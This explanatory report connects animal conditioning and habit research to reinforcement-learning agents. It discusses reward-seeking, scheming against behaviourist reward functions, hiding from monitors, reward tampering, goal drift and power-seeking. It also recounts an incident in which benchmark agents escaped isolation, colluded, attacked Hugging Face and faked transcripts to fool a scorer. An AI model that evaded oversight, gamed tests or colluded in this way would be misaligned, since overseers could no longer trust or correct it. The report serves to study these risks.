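A designer can build in a few drives, but an agent has to learn most of what it pursues. Psychologists call the basic form of this learning "conditioning" and study two kinds. In classical conditioning, an outcome follows a cue whatever the animal does. Ivan Pavlov's dogs got food after a sound and began to salivate when they heard the sound. In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's own action, so a rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more often.

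Reinforcement learning has rough counterparts to both classical and operant conditioning. An agent that learns a value function learns which situations lead to reward, much as Pavlov's dogs did, while an agent that adjusts its policy learns which actions lead to reward, like a rat in an operant conditioning experiment.

### How a cue acquires value

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and food, a reward of 1, arrives two steps later. All values start at 0, there is no discounting, and the learning rate α is 0.5. The table shows the TD error at each moment.

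| Trial | When the light comes on | One step later | When the food arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| many | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first trial, only the food causes an error, because the learner did not expect it. Part of the error then moves back one step per trial, as the billing agent's loss did, and reaches the light on the third trial. Eventually the food causes no error, because the learner expects it. If the food then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is −1.

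Campbell and colleagues produced this pattern in mice without any food. They presented an odour and then, on 75% of trials, used light to stimulate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. Over training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and dip when the stimulation didn't come. The effect was small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water, but it suggests a burst of dopamine is enough to start the process.

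A cue that has acquired value can train new actions. If pressing a lever turns on the light, each press produces a TD error of +1 before any food arrives, and the animal presses more. Psychologists call such a cue a *conditioned reinforcer*, and money is the usual human example. For the billing agent, it might be the green tick that appears when a test passes. If food stops following the light, the TD errors turn negative and the light loses its value. But if the green tick comes with reward on every training run, the agent gets no chance to learn that the tick is worthless on its own.

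Animals learn some links between cues and outcomes more easily than others. Rats quickly learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they learn the opposite pairings badly. They can also link nausea to something they tasted hours earlier, which is about how long bad food takes to make them sick. A designer could build a similar bias into an agent by having it blame a wrong invoice only on last month's edits to the invoicing code. The agent would learn faster if that guess were right, but it would learn the wrong lesson if something else caused the error.

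### When a learned response costs the animal its food

The TD rule predicts that a pigeon will come to value a light that precedes food, but not that it will peck the light. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit a key and then delivered grain, whether or not the bird had pecked. As *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) recounts, 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Control birds, for which the light didn't precede food, didn't peck reliably.

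This tendency can spoil a task that an animal has already learned. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) described this problem from their work as animal trainers, when they used food to teach pigs and raccoons to put large coins in a bank. A Macmillan psychology textbook explains that the pigs sometimes pushed the coins around with their snouts, as if rooting for food, and the raccoons rubbed them together. More practice did not stop this behaviour. According to Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), the food-related behaviour emerged as training continued, in response to things that had meant nothing to the animal before. The animals began to treat the coins like food because the coins had come to predict food.

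In Williams and Williams (1969), the light still preceded grain, but a peck at it cancelled the delivery. The pigeons kept pecking anyway, and only one of them collected more than 90% of the available food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* reproduces this with a model that combines two learning systems. One set of parameters fits most of the birds, but the exceptional bird needs different ones. Simulated birds with a strong tendency to peck lose almost half their food, session after session.

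Peter Dayan and colleagues gave a general account of such cases in *The Misbehavior of Value and the Discipline of the Will* (2006). A prediction of reward triggers approach directly, and this built-in response competes with what the animal has learned about the results of its actions. In a simplified version, the bird knows that waiting brings a reward of 1 and pecking brings 0, but it gives this knowledge a weight of only 0.4. The built-in response adds 0.6 × V to pecking, where V is the value of the light. If the bird has been getting food on 90% of trials, pecking scores 0.54 and waiting scores 0.4, so it pecks. Pecking stops the food, so V falls until it is below two thirds and the bird waits again. Waiting brings the food back, which raises V. V therefore hovers around two thirds, and the bird loses about a third of its food even though it has learned that pecking brings none.

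Most artificial agents have no such built-in response. An agent that learns all its actions from their consequences would stop pecking, so the pigeons' mistake probably doesn't carry over. Language models do start reinforcement learning with strong tendencies from human writing, and some of these could interfere in a similar way, but further training tends to remove any tendency that reduces reward. A learned goal that doesn't reduce reward in training is more worrying for designers.

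### What reward training instils

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent learns a goal that fitted the rewards in training, then competently pursues that goal in a situation where it no longer matches what the designer wanted. The billing agent could do this even if all its rewards in training were correct.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks people provide the clearest examples of learned values overruling expected reward. The brain's built-in reward function would score an addictive drug very highly, yet many people refuse to try one because they don't want to become addicted. Some recovering alcoholics even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so in effect they edit their reward function to agree with their values. Most of us would call that wise, but to an engineer who had written the reward function, it would look like an agent avoiding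 the rewarded outcome and tampering with its own rewards.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against the view that an agent trained on reward ends up wanting reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a billing agent that is a reward optimizer would rather change its recorded score to a pass than fix a bug without being scored.

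Turner argues that a reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. For example, someone goes out for pizza thinking "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the shop is nearby". When the pizza tastes good, the brain strengthens those thoughts and the decision to go. None of the thoughts was about reward, so the person comes to care more about friends and pizza. Only someone who was already thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" would have that thought strengthened.

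The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts away trash. Once the robot is clever enough to understand the button, it could press the button itself. But it would foresee that this would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash lying around. It would judge this a bad plan because by then it values putting trash away.

The theorems showing that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the most reward assume that the learner keeps trying everything. Turner points out that if human learning met that condition, the value of cocaine on the other side of the world would propagate back from state to state until everyone set out to get some. Training does select for agents that get a lot of reward, as is often argued, but it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training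 maze is the only red object, training also selects for agents that seek red objects.

This is a good argument against assuming that reward-seeking is inevitable, but it is weaker as a forecast. Turner analysed a family of algorithms that adjust a policy directly, and left open how pretraining a language model would affect this conclusion. Pretraining probably matters a lot, because a language model has read about rewards, graders and AI systems that chase them long before it receives its first reward, so thoughts about reward are already there to strengthen. Turner has since given up one argument for this reason and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, though still not something ordinary training would produce spontaneously. Turner's essay also observes that most people, offered a choice between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza, would probably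 take the pleasure, which is awkward for its argument.

Varied training may favour reward-seeking too. If an agent trains on a hundred kinds of task, thinking about what the grader will check helps with all of them, so it gets strengthened far more often than a wish for correct invoices, which helps with only one. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post about toy models of how reward-seeking emerges, argues that this happens if what the agent learns on one task transfers to the others. The comment adds that an agent that reasons explicitly about reward might also find good strategies sooner, even if it reasons badly at first.

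Trained agents seem more likely to want reward along with other things than to want only reward or not want it at all. Turner expects capable agents to have a secondary desire for reward that is weaker than their desires for other things. Byrnes reaches a similar view with a different argument. An agent will care about something besides reward if training has attached value to something else at least once. Preventing any desire for reward would be much harder, because an agent that understands its own training will almost certainly notice that reward accompanies everything it likes.

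Another proposal is that agents treat rewards as evidence about what is valuable. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx gives the example of wanting a donut, reading that it contains 600 calories, and wanting it less. An inference changes the value directly, without any reward or punishment. Language-model agents can also change their plans after reading something, so any theory in which only rewards can alter an agent's values looks incomplete. The proposal still leaves open what the agent takes rewards to be evidence of.

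These views are hard to separate experimentally, because an agent that hard-codes the answer to a test might want reward or just want the test to pass. Even an agent that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. A clearer test is whether an agent interferes with the reward itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious gaming, then gave them a chance to edit their own reward code. The models edited it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This fits Turner's view, but the models had also learned to behave well from other training, and they were much less capable than today's.

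### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Whichever view is right, the agent learns from what the reward function can detect. Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that this makes nearly every reward function in use dangerous. He calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and their effects on the world. Test suites and models that grade an agent's answers are both behaviourist. Such a function can punish a lie only if somebody catches it.

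Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the billing agent's shortcuts. A shortcut earns −10 when caught and 1 otherwise, while a proper repair, which takes longer, earns 0.5. The average shortcut earns −8.9, so an agent that can't predict when the reviewer will look learns to make repairs. A more capable agent that can predict this learns separate values for the two cases, −10 and 1, and takes the shortcut whenever it expects not to be caught. Catching 99% of shortcuts would lower the average, but an uncaught shortcut would still earn 1. Byrnes compares this to an agent learning that the ghosts in *Pac-Man* are bad to touch except when they turn blue, and argues that an agent that can learn that exception can learn this one.

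Designers could set honeypots, which are staged chances to misbehave, and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes recommends doing this as a check but doesn't expect it to change what the agent wants. A prisoner who has been caught escaping several times learns which escapes fail, but he still wants to leave, and he will walk out if the guards vanish and the gate is open.

Byrnes then makes the much bigger claim that if an agent has learned to like undetected rule-breaking, it would also like to copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power there, since a powerful ally outside the lab could help with almost any goal. He means this mainly for future agents that learn and plan much as a brain does, and for language models only if reinforcement learning becomes the source of most of their ability. The claim is about what the agent would want if it were sure of success, not whether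 it would ever get the chance.

The best reply in the comments on the essay points out that rewards depend on what an agent did over a limited period, such as the length of a training run. Seizing power would earn reward only if it brought results within that period, which is currently short, so the commenter would expect "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". Byrnes answers that planning doesn't depend on such a limit. His ten-year-old son has a thirty-year career plan, although the boy has had at most ten years of rewards to learn from. In this report's terms, the commenter is talking about the optimization horizon and Byrnes about the goal horizon. The boy's plan shows that the goal horizon can far exceed the optimization horizon, but not that it usually will in an artificial agent, and the plan draws heavily on other people's careers. Another commenter expects the training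 period to grow to a year or even ten, because the most valuable jobs take a long time.

The same critic objects that monitors only need to be good enough that the agent can't *systematically* exploit them, and that it is unfair to assume the agent cheats flawlessly while the monitor makes mistakes. In the example, this depends on how well the agent can predict the reviewer. If its predictions are right only slightly more often than chance, the shortcut remains a bad bet. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants could limit how far the agent drifts, but he maintains that the agent would still want to evade them.

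Another commenter suggests subtracting a large penalty for uncertainty, say five standard deviations, from the reward function's estimate. A bizarre plan with an estimated reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would then score −5. This could discourage strange plans, but it wouldn't help with the well-disguised shortcut, which gets a high score with little uncertainty.

### Borrowing from human social drives

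In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls for research on better reward functions. People often behave decently when nobody is watching, and he takes this as a sign that such functions are possible. His main example is human social drives. He thinks they respond partly to what a person is thinking, so the brain's reward function must include some crude way of reading the rest of the brain.

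To make people fear spiders, evolution can build in a detector for a visible spider, but not for the knowledge that one is somewhere in the room. If only the detector triggered the punishment, people would learn to close their eyes. But if a predictor trained by the detector learned which *thoughts* go with spiders, and its output fed into the reward, the thought of an unseen spider would be unpleasant too, and closing their eyes would no longer let people avoid the punishment.

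Byrnes explains two social drives in this way. One makes it painful to believe that a friend is suffering, even a friend far away. The other makes it pleasant to imagine the approval of people one admires. He suspects that people imagine such approval thousands of times a day, usually without noticing, and that this explains much of why they feel pride and follow norms in private. For the billing agent, the equivalent would be a program that reads the agent's internal activity and lowers its reward whenever the agent expects a customer to get a wrong bill, even if no test fails. The penalty would then arrive on the day of the patch instead of at the end of the month.

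A commenter objects that the agent might learn to fool the detector that reads its thoughts. "Follow the rules unless you can get away with it" would become "unless you can hide it from the detector", and Byrnes partly agrees. He also says that a reward isn't safe just because it depends on what happens inside the agent. Curiosity, for example, depends on the agent's internal predictions, and he thinks it makes the problem harder. Humans are also an imperfect model, since people cheat when they can and some feel little for others. Compassion in an AI agent might extend to other AIs and not to humans. Byrnes has a plausible sketch of how the human drives work, but nobody has shown that an agent trained with anything like them would behave better.

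### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack wanted

The largest body of evidence on the motives of real agents comes from an accident during an OpenAI test in July 2026. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark in which each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag" as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on around 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

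Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents could work out the correct flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating, so they put enormous effort into making the cheating look legitimate. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR had little time to check these labels and warns that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

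We would expect agents to take an interest in the scorer if they wanted reward, or if they wanted to pass the test and believed they couldn't do so honestly. Many of the agents knew they were going beyond the task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Yet they had some limits. When an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

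The pattern of concealment supports part of Byrnes's argument. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small faked outputs. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and they wrote their plans in reasoning that people could read. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, so the agents never learned to guard what they wrote there. If that is right, they had learned to hide from whatever might score them, which is a narrower habit than hiding from humans. But the investigation did not cover how training produced any of this behaviour.

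Some agents also gave up their own chances to help the rest. Several left scripts that would report, after their own runs ended, how the scorer worked, when the information could no longer help them. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this. The agents may have picked up a general inclination to help their peers, perhaps from human writing. Or sharing may have been rewarded before, since OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May. Either way, these agents were working towards results that would come after their own runs ended.

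## Habits, plans and subgoals

An agent can keep doing something after the result has stopped mattering. Suppose the billing agent was trained to copy each day's invoices into an old accounting system, with a checker rewarding every copy. The company then shuts that system down and tells the agent. If the agent was copying invoices for the sake of the accounts, it will stop. If it continues, the copying is probably a habit triggered by seeing a finished invoice. Nobody could have told whether it was a habit while the old system was running.

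### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists use an outcome-devaluation test to distinguish habits from goal-directed control. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and the rest averse to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the earned food was sucrose pellets and the aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it produced nothing, so they could not learn during the test that pressing now led to a food they disliked.

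The rats averse to the food they had earned pressed the lever less. Both groups had acquired aversions of similar strength, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats must have known which food the lever produced and judged that food by its new value. This result is evidence of goal-directed control, although people often cite the experiment in discussions of habit. In later experiments with much longer training, rats did form habits and kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

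Long training doesn't always have this effect. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) reports that goal-directed control seemed to grow with training in rats rewarded for completing a number of presses. Habits form more readily when food becomes available after a period of time, perhaps because pressing faster brings little extra food and the link between pressing and food is harder to notice.

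An action's distance from the reward also affects how readily it changes when the reward loses its value. Balleine and colleagues had thirsty rats perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Half the rats became ill straight afterwards and half only after a six-hour delay, which was too long for them to associate the illness with the sucrose. The next day, the rats that had developed an aversion to sucrose performed the second action less often than the other rats, but the first just as often. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sucrose again before the test also performed the first action less often. In an agent's long routine, the opening steps could likewise be the last to adjust when the routine's goal changes.

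### Habits are hard to produce in people

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to make people more habitual by training them longer. In one experiment, participants pressed a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist or the other. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist's electrodes and told the participants. Other versions used loud noises, coins that lost their value in a "stock market crash", and snacks that participants had just eaten until they wanted no more.

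| Task | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a shock | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Avoid a noise | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Earn coins | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Earn snacks, New York | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Earn snacks, Amsterdam | 16 blocks | 96 blocks |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training produced stronger habits. In the shock task, participants cut their responses by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. The noise task came closest to a significant effect (p = 0.06), but the group with 96 trials per cue was, if anything, more flexible than the group with 48. The two snack experiments were attempts to replicate the only earlier demonstration of the effect in people, which Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009.

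Newer methods have done better. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game on participants' phones, and habits increased with the length of training. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responding in about an hour, though one version of the task excluded around half its participants and nobody has yet compared the task with other measures of habit. People probably do form habits through repetition, but most can override them in a laboratory, where they are told clearly that an outcome is now worthless and have little else to think about.

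### Stored values and planning

Daw, Niv and Dayan's *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) uses two standard kinds of reinforcement learning to explain why a brain would have two ways of choosing. A *model-free* learner stores one number for each action, as in TD learning. A *model-based* learner remembers what each action leads to and works out that action's value when needed by searching a tree of possible futures.

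Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then enter a food tray. The planner and the learner that stores values both value pressing at 1. When the food becomes worthless, the planner follows the tree from the press to the delivery to the food, finds that the food is worth 0, and so values pressing at 0. The other learner's stored value remains 1 because it contains no record of which food it came from. It will fall only when the rat presses the lever again and gets the bad food.

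Planning has its own cost. Real trees are too large to search completely, so each extra step of search adds error. Stored values need no search, but they learn slowly because news of a reward has to travel back one step at a time. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain tracks how uncertain each estimate is and acts on the more certain one. The variances below are invented, but they show how the rule works when each step of search adds 0.01:

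| Action after long training | Stored value | Planning | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the tray | 0.020 | 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.015 | Planning |
| Press the lever | 0.020 | 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025 | Stored value |
| Press the lever, with a second action for a second food | 0.035 | 0.010 + 0.020 = 0.030 | Planning |

Early in training, planning controls both the lever press and the tray entry because it learns more from each experience. Later, the stored value controls the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but planning still controls the tray entry. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so planning keeps control. Simulations of the full model reproduced all of these patterns from rat experiments. The effects of brain damage are also consistent with the model. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay goal-directed even after long training,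 and rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex act habitually even after moderate training.

On this account a habit is a sensible approximation, and both systems pursue the same reward. But the rule is weak in devaluation tests, because a stored value's uncertainty reflects past experience and a general expectation that things change, and doesn't rise when somebody announces a particular change. The stored value for copying invoices would be wrong but still have low uncertainty. A designer using this rule would want announcements to raise the uncertainty of every stored value they might affect.

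### Repetition without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argue in *Habits without Values* (2019) that habits do not depend on stored values. In their model, taking an action in a situation directly strengthens the tendency to take it there again, regardless of the outcome. In the simplest such rule, each repetition moves the habit's strength a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. If that fraction is a tenth, a habit that starts at 0 reaches 0.65 after ten repetitions and exceeds 0.99 after fifty. Reward affects habits only indirectly, by leading a goal-directed system to choose an action often enough for it to become habitual.

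The two accounts imply different ways to change a habit. Shenhav told The Brown Daily Herald in *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) that if habits rest on values, relearning what the outcome is worth should be enough to change them. If they don't, people have to relearn the behaviour itself.

The phone-game study gives some support to Miller and colleagues. In an exploratory analysis, people who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed after devaluation, the opposite of what Daw and colleagues' account suggests. But participants who engaged more with the game, and so got more practice and rewards, were also more likely to stay goal-directed, which is hard to explain if practice alone makes a habit.

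Language-model agents have something of both. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce recorded actions, which strengthens them without any reward. Reinforcement learning uses rewards, but a method such as GRPO produces only a policy, with no stored value for "copy the invoices" that somebody could lower. The model's weights usually stay fixed after deployment, so a hundred pointless copies wouldn't weaken the tendency either. Unlike a rat, the agent can read a message that the old system is gone, but a trained routine can persist if it is strong enough to override that message.

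### A devaluation test for language-model agents

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes two ways to devalue an outcome for a trained agent. Experimenters can set the outcome's reward to zero without notice, or they can tell the agent that the outcome is worthless. The silent version mainly measures how quickly an agent unlearns. An agent with fixed weights couldn't know about the change, so its persistence wouldn't be evidence of habit. Telling the agent is closer to what Adams and Dickinson did, since their rats had learned about the food's devaluation before the final test.

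The company could save copies of the billing agent's model after short and long training on the invoice routine. It would tell each copy that nobody uses the old accounts any more. It should not add "so stop copying", because that would test whether the agent follows orders, not whether it connects the action with its outcome. The agent would then process a batch of invoices while its tools returned neutral messages. The company would instead tell a matched copy that some unrelated report had become worthless, just as the rats in the control group became averse to the free food. Afterwards it would ask each copy what the routine produces, as de Wit and colleagues asked their participants, because an agent that never knew this would also keep copying.

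Part of this is easier with software than with animals, because the control can be an identical copy. Schulz and Scheuber also recommend starting a fresh conversation, which removes any behavior that depends on the earlier text and leaves any that comes from the weights. But a language model has been trained on text about habits, and none of the 43 studies of machine "psychopathology" that they reviewed ruled out the possibility that the model was extrapolating from human descriptions. A test should therefore score what the agent does with its tools and give little weight to what it writes about its own habits.

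Nobody seems to have published a complete devaluation test of a language-model agent. The closest test is in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), which examines agents at successive stages of supervised fine-tuning. It takes a recorded moment from a task, replaces the task with one for which the recorded action is wrong, and keeps the rest of the context. Automated and human checks confirm that the new task is possible and that the old action doesn't suit it. The test then measures how often the model takes the old action anyway. This shows whether the agent responds to a new goal, whereas a devaluation test keeps the task and changes what an outcome is worth. The paper's test would still catch an agent that keeps copying invoices after the company has asked for something else.

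Reinforcement learning could make such persistence better or worse, since the familiar action usually earns the reward, but so does switching at the right moment. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this with small language models in a puzzle game where, for example, a key that has always opened a chest stops working. The researchers could calculate exactly when an ideal player would try another tool. Training taught the models to switch only if they already switched occasionally. If a model switches once in 1,000 attempts, 500 attempts have only a 39% chance of including a switch, while 4,000 have a 98% chance. In the experiments, a switch that training had failed to teach did appear after four to eight times as much training. A company that wants its agent to drop old routines should therefore include changes of instruction in training, and check that the agent sometimes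 responds to them correctly before relying on reward to reinforce that behavior.

Persistence is easy to mistake for commitment to a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) considered measuring goal-directedness by how many times an agent repeats a measurement when each repeat adds less information. But language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, and by the paper's own account, this measure can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

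### Treating a routine as one action

A routine can also help an agent plan. Choosing every keystroke of a six-month job separately would be impractical, so designers group actions into larger units. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined the standard unit, called an *option*, in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999). An option consists of the states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. For example, an option for repairing a rounding fault could start whenever that bug is open and stop when the tests pass.

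An agent chooses between options as it does between actions, but it has to account for how long they take. If an option lasts k steps and ends in state s′, its value is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

Rewards during the option are discounted step by step as usual, and the value of the final state is multiplied by γᵏ, where k is the number of steps the option takes. Suppose γ = 0.9. A shortcut takes one step, gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 4. A repair takes five steps and leads to a state worth 10, while a complete rewrite takes thirty steps and leads to a state worth 12. Each step of the repair or the rewrite gives a reward of −0.1.

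| Option | Correct value, using γᵏ | Value if the end state gets only one γ |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Repair | −0.4 + 5.9 = 5.5 | 8.6 |
| Rewrite | −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.4 (after rounding) | 9.8 |

The correct formula favours the repair. Discounting only once per option makes the rewrite look best, because its thirty steps count as one. Discounting a language-model agent by turn carries the same risk, because the agent may read a single file in one turn and start a two-day job in another.

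Options speed up learning because each pass carries a loss back by a whole option instead of one step. With 20-step options, a loss travels back 200 steps in ten passes. But options don't make the agent more patient, because a reward 200 steps away still gets a weight of γ²⁰⁰.

An agent that always finishes what it started can, like an overtrained rat, keep working toward an outcome that has lost its value. If the owner announces two steps into the repair that the affected customers are leaving, the repaired state might now be worth only 1. The three remaining steps are then worth −0.27 + 0.73 = 0.46, and the agent would do better to abandon the repair for anything worth more. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that switching whenever another option has a higher value never makes the overall policy worse. But the values have to be current. An agent that relies on its stored estimate still values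 continuing at 7.0, so it carries on with the repair.

### Managers and workers

A person or part of the agent has to choose the subgoals. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton had the agent learn to choose them. A manager gives a worker a command, such as to reach a certain region of a maze, and the worker learns to carry it out. There can be several layers, with each manager working for the one above. A worker is rewarded for obeying even if the maze's real goal is elsewhere, so it can learn useful skills before its manager has learned to give sensible commands. In their maze, the hierarchy explored more efficiently than ordinary Q-learning.

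*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2017) applied the scheme to neural networks. The manager sets a direction in the network's representation of the game, and the worker earns extra reward for moving in that direction over the next several steps. The two can use different discount factors, so the manager can give more weight to distant rewards while the worker focuses on the next few moves. Because the manager and worker have separate jobs, this arrangement doesn't need to add up values at different discount rates, the step that led to procrastination in Pitis's example.

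When a manager sets subgoals for a worker that is motivated by the subgoal alone, the worker may meet the subgoal in a way that defeats its purpose. If the manager's command is "all tests pass by Friday", the worker can satisfy it by rewriting the tests. A far-sighted manager could learn to stop giving that command, but only if its own reward eventually reflects the resulting errors, such as wrong invoices.

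### Subgoals for web agents

Language models can propose subgoals in plain words that people can read and check. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) examined why web agents fail. They found that the most common problem was getting stuck partway, often repeating the same few actions. This accounted for 42% to 49% of outcomes in the models they examined. They tested two possible fixes on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks.

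One method adds subgoals without changing the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of them, such as "open the to-do list" and "open the first item". At each step it reviews its past actions, marks off the subgoals it has completed and plans for the next one. This raised its success rate from 23.0% to 32.1%, or about 15 more tasks. The gain was largest on a site for managing code, where success rose from 30% to 50%, but success on a discussion forum fell from 31.6% to 26.3%.

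The other method uses subgoals in training. A second network, the potential critic, learns to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Its training labels come from successful attempts and rise in a straight line between completed subgoals. For example, if the agent completes two of three subgoals by step 4 of a nine-step attempt, the label is 0.67 at step 4, about 0.87 at step 7 and 1 at the end. The agent then earns a small extra reward whenever estimated progress rises. The researchers acknowledge that the scheme doesn't meet the exact conditions of the shaping theorem.

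| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Full method without the potential critic | about 35% |
| Full method | 43.0% |

Most of the improvement from 6.4% to 43.0% came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the subgoal rewards added about 8 points. That is still a useful gain, and the share of attempts that got stuck fell from about 33% after fine-tuning to 21%. But the share that stopped with a wrong answer rose to about 31%, partly because the automatic judge tended to check whether the agent had reached the right page rather than what answer it gave.

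Subgoals are also an imperfect guide to success. Attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded 79% of the time, and only 60% of successful attempts completed them all. An agent motivated to complete subgoals for their own sake would sometimes complete them all and still fail the task, or pass up a quicker route.

Wang and colleagues describe their training as "compiling" planning into intuition. In Daw and colleagues' terms, the agent stores what it would otherwise have to work out. The written checklist is easier to update, because the owner can cross out an item. If a website or an instruction changes, the compiled routine may need retraining. This drawback doesn't show up on fixed benchmark tasks, because their goals stay the same.

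### Keeping a goal under pressure

Pursuing subgoals for a long time could also change what an agent is working towards. To test this, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal in their instructions, then exposed them to competing goals. In some runs, the agent received messages pressing it to pursue a different goal. In others, it first had to pursue a different goal as a means to its original one, then return to the original. The researchers scored drift by how far the agent's choices departed from a neutral baseline.

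Every agent drifted from its goal to some degree, and drifted more in long tasks that required it to adapt and when messages pushed against that goal. The best one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. That model dates from 2024, so current agents may well do better.

The likely cause resembles a habit that forms within a single run. Arike and colleagues found that agents became more prone to matching patterns as the context grew. After hundreds of similar actions, the context is mostly a record of those actions, and a language model tends to continue the pattern in its text. The model's weights don't change and the agent receives no reward, so Miller and colleagues' account of habit fits this better than one based on stored values. Three months of urgent fixes could fill the billing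 agent's context with quick patches and make another more likely, even though the instruction to keep the code maintainable is still at the top.

Forgetting is another possible explanation, but at most a partial one. Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Backlund and Petersson, has agents run a simulated vending-machine business. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites it as showing that even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of over 20 million tokens. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's context filled up.

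If the pattern is only in the context, the company can remove it by starting a new conversation with the original instructions. But the new copy would need to know what work had been done, and agents usually get this from notes an earlier copy wrote. If those notes list three months of quick patches as the normal way to close a bug, they would pass the pattern on.

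## Training on short horizons with far-sighted approval

An agent that cares about the distant future has reason to prepare for it, and some preparations are useful whatever the agent wants. Money, computing power and influence over the people in charge would help the billing agent whether it cared about correct invoices or only about passing tests. Safety researchers worry that a capable agent would acquire these things in ways that harm people. One response is to shorten the optimization horizon, so that training never rewards an action for its later results, and to have an overseer consider the long term when judging each action.

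### Why patience favours keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of part of this worry. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

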